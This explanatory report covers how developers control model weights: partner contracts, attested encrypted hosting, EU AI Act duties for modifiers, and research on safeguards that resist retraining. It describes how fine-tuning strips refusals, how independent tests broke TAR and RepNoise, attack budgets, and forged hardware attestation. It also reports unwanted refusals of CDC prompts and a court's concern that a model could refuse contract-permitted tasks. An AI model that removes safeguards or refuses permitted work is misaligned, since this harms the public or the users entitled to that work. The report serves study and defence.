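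OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. On 28 August, after SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end access on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) describes those 76 days as the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it couldn't trust the new owner, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking its terms, so without the change-of-control clause it might have had to wait for a breach and then prove it.

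A developer can also use a clause like this to weaken a competitor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal turned model access into a competitive tool, and OpenAI sells a rival coding product, Codex. IDC also noted that programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts. They would then have dealt with OpenAI directly, so OpenAI could have acted against one programmer without cutting off the rest.

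OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement covering its GPT-6 models. By then, SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Neither company has published those protections, and Clubic notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power, but outsiders can't tell whether it used that power to get better safeguards or better commercial terms.

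If OpenAI had delivered the weights to Cursor, the shutoff would have depended on Cursor deleting them.

### Hosting weights the partner cannot read

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and while they travel over a network. To run the model, however, an ordinary computer has to decrypt them into its memory, where an administrator can copy them. Confidential computing uses processors that also encrypt part of the memory and block the machine's operator from reading it. It works in six steps:

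1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the partner, but keeps the key on a server that it controls.
2. The partner starts a protected area on its machine. As the software for running the model loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
3. The software creates a temporary pair of keys, one secret and one public. It also receives a random number from the developer's key server.
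4. The processor produces a hardware report containing the measurement, the version of its built-in software, the random number and a hash of the temporary public key. It signs the report with a secret key inside the chip, which the manufacturer has certified. An AI accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, produces a similar report.
5. The key server checks the signatures and the random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. It then compares the measurement with that of the software the developer approved.
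6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it and load the model. If anything differs, the server sends nothing.

For example, the partner might add a line of code that saves the decrypted weights to disk. That would change the software's measurement, and the key server would refuse to release the key.

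The method protects the weights against the partner's own administrators, other customers on the same machine and anyone who steals its disks. It also lets the developer suspend the service, either by refusing to release the key the next time the machine restarts or by approving only software that requests permission every hour and erases the key if it gets no answer. When the contract ends, the developer can destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy useless.

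A measurement shows which program is running, but not whether that program is secure. If the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, the weights can still leak. Attackers may also learn secrets from the timing of operations or from patterns of memory access.

Physical access is a more serious problem, because the partner owns the machine. In 2025 academic researchers attached inexpensive devices to the memory of Intel and AMD servers and extracted secret keys from protected areas, sometimes including the keys that sign hardware reports. Someone with a signing key can forge a report and have the key that decrypts the weights sent to an unprotected machine. The contract should therefore restrict who can enter the server room and require the partner to install security updates by a deadline.

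Sealed hosting also doesn't prevent misuse through ordinary queries. A customer can still ask the model for help with an attack, and a competitor can still train on its answers. The developer gets usage logs only if the approved software records and sends them. Partners will reasonably want to inspect that software, because it could also send their customers' data to the developer without the partners knowing.

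The partner can fine-tune the model if the approved software allows it, but the tuned model must also stay encrypted because it contains the developer's weights. The partner could then own a model that it can't read or move. A fair contract would at least let the partner keep its training data and delete the tuned model when the partner leaves. The contract should also state what happens if the developer's key server fails, because the partner's service could then stop even though no one is at fault.

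Gomes proposes hardware protections like these as a third option besides publishing or withholding weights. He also argues that no single mechanism is enough, and lists older hardware and the difficulty of running attestation at scale among the obstacles. Larkspur's base weights are no longer secret, but these protections could still help secure the partner's private fine-tuned version.

### Delivering weights the partner can copy

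Once a partner has an ordinary copy, the developer depends on the partner's records and its own right to inspect them. Cooley points out that organisations that run a model themselves become responsible for access controls, monitoring, security flaws and compliance with laws on reporting data breaches. They may also lack an indemnity, which is a supplier's promise to cover certain legal claims. A developer could offer one on condition that the partner keeps the agreed safeguards switched on, giving the partner a financial reason to do so.

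Large cloud companies often have enough bargaining power to keep the monitoring to themselves, as Amazon does on Bedrock. The developer should then ask for regular figures on suspended customers and for an independent auditor who can read a sample of the logs. The auditor can report whether the cloud company follows the rules, and the developer doesn't need to see customers' prompts.

The contract needs to specify who owns a fine-tuned model. The partner can own an adapter while the developer owns the base model, but full fine-tuning mixes the two companies' work in every weight. In that case, the contract could let the partner own its data and changes but forbid it to use the combined model after the agreement ends. The developer may also want to test each new version before launch, because fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

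Deletion is the hardest term to check. It has to cover backups, quantized copies and fine-tuned versions. An auditor can compare the partner's storage with its list of versions, and a senior employee can sign a statement that the files are gone. Neither step proves that nobody kept a copy on a separate disk.

Google uses this arrangement, with much less negotiation, for AlphaFold 3. The model predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules and how they fit together, which helps researchers design medicines but could in principle help someone design a toxin. The code is public under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, but researchers have to apply for the weights. According to Google's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, access is free for non-commercial use and entirely at Google's discretion, and the company aims to answer requests within two or three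 business days.

On the application, researchers give their organisation's website and state whether they plan to share the weights with colleagues, for instance on a shared computing cluster. Successful applicants receive a download link by email, according to a Boston University guide.

People may use the AlphaFold 3 weights only if they received them directly from Google, whereas a flow-down clause would let a recipient pass them on under the same terms. The University of Hong Kong interprets this rule strictly. Its guide, *AlphaFold 3*, tells every user to request and download a personal copy. Google therefore has a direct agreement with each user, but one university may hold dozens of separate copies, any of which could leak.

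The terms for AlphaFold 3 limit both its weights and its predictions to non-commercial use by or for organisations such as universities, research institutes and government bodies, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). For AlphaGenome, a related model for studying DNA, Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* define outputs to include predictions from modified versions of the weights, so users can't avoid the limits on outputs by fine-tuning the model first.

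These conditions do more to keep out drug companies than to identify dangerous users, since someone at a university can also misuse a model. Google DeepMind also hosts a version that offers a more limited choice of ligands, the molecules that bind to a protein. The company can control which molecules people enter on its own server, but it relies on a researcher's promise once they have downloaded the model.

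### Classified and offline networks

A customer with a secure network may refuse any connection to the developer. Sealed hosting could still work if the key server were inside the network, but the customer would then control it and could ignore a suspension. The logs would also stay inside the network, so the developer would have to rely almost entirely on trust that the customer was following the terms on use.

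Anthropic had little more than trust to rely on in its work for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026, the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

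Those bans were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. The monitoring system recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

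In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

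The department held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company that the department had other suppliers and that they would never have a veto over it. In January he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

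On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. His department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

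Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. The department's risk assessment had relied on Anthropic having secret access to Claude after delivery, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access.

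On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department believed its contract allowed. It held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

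Both courts' points about the technology can be true. A developer with no access to a delivered model can't alter or switch off that copy, but it can train refusals into the weights before delivery or into the next version. Unwanted refusals do happen. In 2025 Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

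A contract can reduce this worry. The developer could list the refusals it deliberately trained into the model, and the customer could test each new version before installing it and keep the old one. An inspector with the necessary security clearance could read the risk scores and report breaches, to address the developer's worry. These terms would not have settled whether the two bans belonged in the contract.

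The dispute remained open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not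 bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

### What the developer can check

The table compares the developer's evidence in each arrangement. The last column assumes that the customer holds the weights and allows no outside inspector.

| Question | Resale | Sealed hosting | Delivered weights | Closed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model, and for what? | Developer's logs, though the reseller may know the customers' names | Logs, if the approved software sends them | Partner's logs and an audit | Trust |
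| Has anyone fine-tuned it? | Developer's records | Approved software can prevent or record it | Partner's records and an audit | Trust |
| Has anyone copied the weights? | Partner never has them | Hardware reports, unless someone defeats the protection | Mostly trust | Trust |
| Can the developer suspend use? | Yes, immediately | Yes, by withholding the key | Only if the partner complies | Only if the customer complies |
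| Has the partner deleted the weights? | Nothing to delete | Developer can destroy the key | Signed statement and an audit, but no proof | Trust |

Even in a resale arrangement, the developer has to trust the partner about what happens to the model's answers.

### The contract for Larkspur

Larkspur's partner holds a copy of the weights, so the contract needs strong audit terms and remedies that don't require the developer to prove how much a breach cost. That is difficult to prove when the victim is a third party, such as a hospital. The two companies can agree in advance on a fixed payment for a breach, known as liquidated damages. US courts generally enforce such a payment if the loss would be hard to calculate and the sum is a reasonable estimate, but not if it is really a punishment.

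| Term | Evidence of compliance | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Serve only identified companies, within any government limits, that test systems they own or have permission to test | Customer records; auditor's sample of logs | Partner suspends the customer; developer can suspend the partner after repeated failures |
| Fine-tune freely and own the changes, but sign a record for each version that names its parent | Signed records, which the auditor compares with the models in service | Partner withdraws any unrecorded version |
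| Keep logs for 90 days and allow two audits a year | Auditor's report; prompts that the developer sends through a test account and later looks for in the logs | Partner pays for another audit |
| Report suspected theft or serious misuse within 24 hours | Auditor compares security records with the notices sent | Fixed payment; termination if the partner hid the incident |
| Give no copy to anyone else and grant no sub-licences | Audit; a mark unique to the partner's copy | Court order, fixed payment and termination |
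| Give 30 days' notice of a sale of the company | Notice from the partner; public announcements | Developer can end the contract within 60 days of the sale |
| Stop serving the model within four hours of a suspension notice | Developer's test account | Fixed payment for each day of delay |
| Delete all versions and backups within 30 days of termination | Signed statement; auditor's search of storage | Court order and fixed payment |

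The test account costs little to run and doesn't depend on the partner's cooperation. If the developer sends 50 prompts through it and finds only 40 in the partner's logs, the logs are incomplete. The account can't detect a second copy of the model that the partner runs for private customers.

The public release weakens this contract because, after termination, the partner could delete everything, download Larkspur again and continue under the public licence. The developer can prevent some of this if the contract covers every copy of Larkspur the partner uses, wherever it came from, and keeps the most important restrictions in force after termination. The partner may care more about losing early access to the next model, which it can't download.

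## Making weights harder to retrain

A licence that bans harmful retraining is unlikely to stop someone like the stranger behind Nightjar. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, despite the ban in Meta's terms. A developer can instead try to build the restriction into the weights, so that harmful retraining fails or becomes much more expensive, but it has to do this before release.

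Most chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so their weights already contain one safeguard. This training changes how the model answers but leaves its knowledge in place. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove the safeguard. A step is one update of the weights, based on one batch of examples.

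### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learns something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset, and removed documents related to biological weapons before training others.

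Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a list and kept it if it contained fewer than two. A small language model then checked the rest and rejected those that seemed to be about the dangerous subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the first, 8.4% of the main dataset.

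O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless but closely related to weapons work. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version that hides the list of choices. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, with little or no loss on general tests.

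The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology papers of the kind they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the original training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

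A weaker filter may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, its open-weight model family. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was trained on the full amount, and found similar scores in biology. Half of a very large collection is probably still enough to learn from.

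Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes almost anywhere. They tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these were not consistently harder to retrain.

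Larkspur is a difficult case because the skill that makes it useful, finding software flaws, also makes it dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering training data can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security. Much of the same text teaches both. Larkspur's developer could filter out weapons-related biology, which security teams would hardly miss, but removing everything about software flaws would defeat the model's purpose.

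### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer can also keep the knowledge in the training data and try to make it hard to recover later. The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats four steps:

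1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attack worked.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would work less well.
4. Adjust them again to preserve the model's performance on harmless text.

In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of R(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × H(θ),

where R is high when an attack succeeds and H is high when the model does badly on harmless text. The average covers many simulated attacks, and the two λs set how much each goal matters.

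The choice of R mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors large, it learned to produce huge errors for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain about the dangerous material worked better, and eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports that TAR, tested against up to 26 attacks, withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Another version of the paper, which Qi and colleagues quote, claims up to 5,000 steps.

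### How durability claims fared in later tests

Qi and colleagues reran the original experiments on TAR and on RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal processing of harmful material towards random noise. For RepNoise, they used the original model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the attacker's training examples. They ran each attack five times. At two of the settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. TAR also failed in some runs when only the random choices changed.

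An attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep the best result. If each attempt has a 20% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A researcher who ran the attack only once would probably see it fail and conclude that the safeguard was durable.

Other small changes, such as different training software or a slightly different format for the test questions, also altered the results. Qi and colleagues recommend that claims about a model's resistance to retraining be as specific as the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A claim about a model should likewise state which attacks the testers tried and how much effort they put into each.

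Casper and colleagues found that safeguards against retraining do much worse in independent tests than their inventors claim. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best safeguards added after pretraining lasted only several hundred steps when tested independently.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, testing 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, five of them with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful, as when one model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

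Answers to harmful requests were graded from 0 to 1 on how willing, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. TAR lowered the highest score of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights suggest that larger models are just as easy to alter.

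Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, one model's harm score was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Booster made little difference against a full-strength attack. It might therefore suit an honest partner whose customer data contains a little harmful text, but it wouldn't stop a stranger who attacks at full strength.

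TamperBench didn't test data filtering, so it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but filtering still needs the same kind of independent test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a thorough fine-tuning test is incomplete, because people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations with fewer resources, without changing the weights.

### What an attacker has to spend

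Researchers often measure resistance in training steps, but steps vary in size. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 10,000 steps of 16 passages, or 160,000 passages. Some of the TAR attacks that Qi and colleagues examined used 1,000 steps of 64 passages, or 64,000. The *Deep Ignorance* attack therefore had ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many passages. Computing power and money are better measures for comparing attacks.

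The longest attack took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. They accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands.

They think good training data may be a greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and data about real weapons would require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars. Casper and colleagues are less sure that the need for data would hold attackers back, and nobody has established how much they would need.

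How much protection a high retraining cost provides also depends on the attacker's other options, because a sensible attacker will choose the cheapest. Suppose it would cost $50,000 to restore the missing biology in a filtered model, but an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download. The filter then adds nothing to the attacker's costs. It becomes useful only if other developers filter their models too, or if the filtered model is better than the unfiltered one in ways that matter to the attacker.

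An attacker could also avoid the safeguards by training a new model. Larkspur's original training took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take about 5.4 × 10¹⁹, or one fifty-thousandth as many. Even if a safeguard were a thousand times more durable than the best in these experiments, removing it would still take far less computation than training another Larkspur.

### Attacking the model before release

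Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train an equally good model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some adjustment the model kept its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to improve its biology and hacking skills. The biology version also learned to use a web browser for research.

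The retrained model improved substantially on many biology tests. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower than o3 on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. The model's average score on these was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than that of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

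Training on 264 security puzzles barely improved the hacking version. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which more security training didn't fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also found that other open models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and it released the weights.

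This kind of study can justify a release even if the safeguards are easy to remove, because it estimates what an attacker would have after removing them. But the estimate depends on how strong the attack is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the missing biology might have helped. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although outsiders ran some of the tests. The findings apply to one model from 2025 and can't show that later, more capable models are safe to publish.

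Comparing a model with those already available can also make every release look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising, if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute risk too.

Few developers publish such tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful before release. Larkspur's developer could retrain it on hacking tasks and, if the retrained version were too dangerous, give the original model only to hosting partners.

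### Keeping part of the model back

A developer could publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own server. The user's computer would do part of the calculation, send the intermediate numbers to the server and wait for a reply. The developer could refuse service to people who misuse the model, leaving them with an incomplete model.

Casper and colleagues describe two main problems with keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server. The first is speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token needs another exchange with the server. If an exchange takes a twentieth of a second, a 1,000-token answer takes an extra 50 seconds. The second problem is that attackers can train a replacement for the missing layers. This is easy when the hidden part is small, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to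 prevent it.

Another option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Larkspur has 30 billion. A developer could also lock a model to approved hardware, much as in the encrypted hosting arrangements for partners, but users would need specialised machines.

None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, since users can't run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues see them mainly as possible steps toward full publication.

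### Honest users and missing knowledge

Safeguards against retraining can also hinder legitimate work. A vaccine laboratory might need virology that the developer filtered out of the model's training data. It would have to teach the model that material just as an attacker would, though it has experts and can obtain good data lawfully. The developer could also give the laboratory an unfiltered version under contract. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting trusted users to a database of the missing knowledge.

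Defences like TAR can make a model worse for everyone who uses it, including people who never fine-tune it. TAR lowers the model's general test score, and in TamperBench, two other defences reduced Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%. Few people would choose a model that scores this low when better ones are free.

A user can also get around filtering by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a research abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

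O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, where a model could combine dozens of papers that a novice wouldn't understand. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online. If the same is true of models, a filtered model with a search tool might still be less useful to an attacker than one trained on the subject. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

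## Who is responsible after a modification under EU law

Developers can't reliably stop people from retraining published models, so the law has to establish who is responsible for the retrained versions. The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates models separately from the products that contain them, which it calls AI systems. Under the Act, a company that alters a model can become responsible for the model, its own product, both or neither.

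The Act's duties for models fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name in the course of a commercial activity. This applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses 10²³ training operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, so Larkspur, at 2.7 × 10²⁴, is well above it.

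Providers have stricter safety duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold separate from those in export law. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Designation is a real possibility for a model as good at hacking as Larkspur.

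These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, took effect a few days earlier. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed other parts of the Act but rolled back nothing that already applied.

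### The one-third test

The EU AI Act recognises that people can fine-tune one model into another, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't state how large a change must be before the person who made it becomes responsible. The European Commission tried to answer this in its guidelines, which say that someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks for a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

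The Commission accepts an estimate of six operations per parameter per token for some large, dense transformer models, which use all their parameters for every token. If Larkspur is one of these, a third of its original training compute is 9 × 10²³ operations. The partner's fine-tuning took 3.6 × 10²⁰, or about 0.013% of the original. To reach a third, the partner would need to train on 9 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 30 billion), or about 5 trillion tokens. Repeated passes over the same text count, so 2,500 passes over its 2 billion tokens would also be enough. The Commission allows estimates to be wrong by up to 30%, but an error of that size would not bring the fine-tuning close to a third.

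The test is relative because a larger model needs more computation to learn from the same text. Under a fixed limit on operations, someone modifying a large model would reach the limit with much less training data than someone modifying a small one.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the one-third threshold. Some companies train much more heavily. Cursor, for example, has said that its own training accounted for most of the computing power used to make Composer 2, which would put that training well over a third of the original model's compute.

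The rule doesn't apply when the original provider keeps training its own model, because the Commission treats every later version as the same model. If a customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's interface, it is less obvious who modified it. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor.

Merging involves no training, so on a natural reading the stranger who made Nightjar stays below the one-third threshold, and quantizing the result doesn't change that. But anyone checking a merged model against the 10²⁵ threshold has to include the compute that went into all the weights they combined. The guidelines don't explain how to count a base that the parents share. If it counts once for each parent, a merge of four fine-tuned Larkspurs comes to about 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Counting the base once seems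 more sensible, since the merged model may be little more capable than Larkspur.

### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers don't publish their training compute. A modifier who doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead:

- about 3.3 × 10²² operations if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model
- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model.

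For a model of Larkspur's size, the lower figure corresponds to about 185 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the normal test. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make its customers responsible much sooner. Larkspur's partner avoids this because the developer's signed record includes the compute figure.

Someone who modifies an ordinary model enough to become a provider under EU law has fairly light duties. Their documentation only has to cover the modification, and their copyright policy and public summary of training data only have to cover the data they added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

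The rule is much stricter for systemic-risk models. If a modifier becomes the provider of a new version, the Commission presumes that version also poses systemic risk. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Few companies are likely to face these duties, because a third of the compute for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is more than Larkspur's entire training used.

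### Small changes that remove safeguards

Compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* argues that the threshold may be inadequate for changes that use little compute but substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. Removing refusals is one example. Even the 300-million-token fine-tuning that researchers used to try to restore dangerous biology knowledge would, on Larkspur, use only one fifty-thousandth of the original compute, and the threshold is almost 17,000 times higher than that. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss this.

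The one-third figure is arguably only a guide. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, so the European Commission could apply it to a small modification with a large effect. But the Commission's own FAQ describes the figure as if it were a firm rule, and a company that relied on the FAQ would have good reason to complain if the AI Office later disagreed. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer answers from the AI Office, in which responsibility may depend on the level of modification and on who controls the resulting system. None of this guidance is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

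The guidelines also imply a better reply. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's risks. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the removal of safeguards with little compute, and take them into account before release. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it applies only to systemic-risk models. Unless the Commission designates Larkspur as one, its developer has no such duty under the Act, and neither does anyone who fine-tunes it.

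Lowering the threshold at which someone who modifies a model becomes its provider wouldn't help much against a stranger who removes a model's safeguards. As the provider of an ordinary model, the stranger could comply by documenting how they removed the safeguards and publishing a summary of the data they used. They may also not be acting commercially, in which case the provider rules wouldn't apply. Most of the extra work would fall on identifiable companies that fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

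Freshfields, a law firm, suggests other criteria, such as whether a modification changes the technical specifications in the model's documentation. This criterion might catch some small but important changes, but it would be harder to apply than a compute estimate, especially if the original documentation were vague.

### What the original developer must document

The table combines the duties in the Commission's FAQ with the effect of the Act's exemption for open-source models.

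| Duty | Who receives it | What it covers | Does it still apply to exempt open-source models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Architecture, training and testing, data, compute and energy use | No |
| Downstream documentation | Companies that build the model into AI systems | Intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, input and output formats, integration instructions, and the type, origin and selection of data | No |
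| Copyright policy | No named recipient | How the provider respects EU copyright, including owners' refusals to let others mine their work | Yes |
| Training summary | The public | The content used for training | Yes |
| EU representative | No named recipient | A contact in the EU for providers based elsewhere | No |

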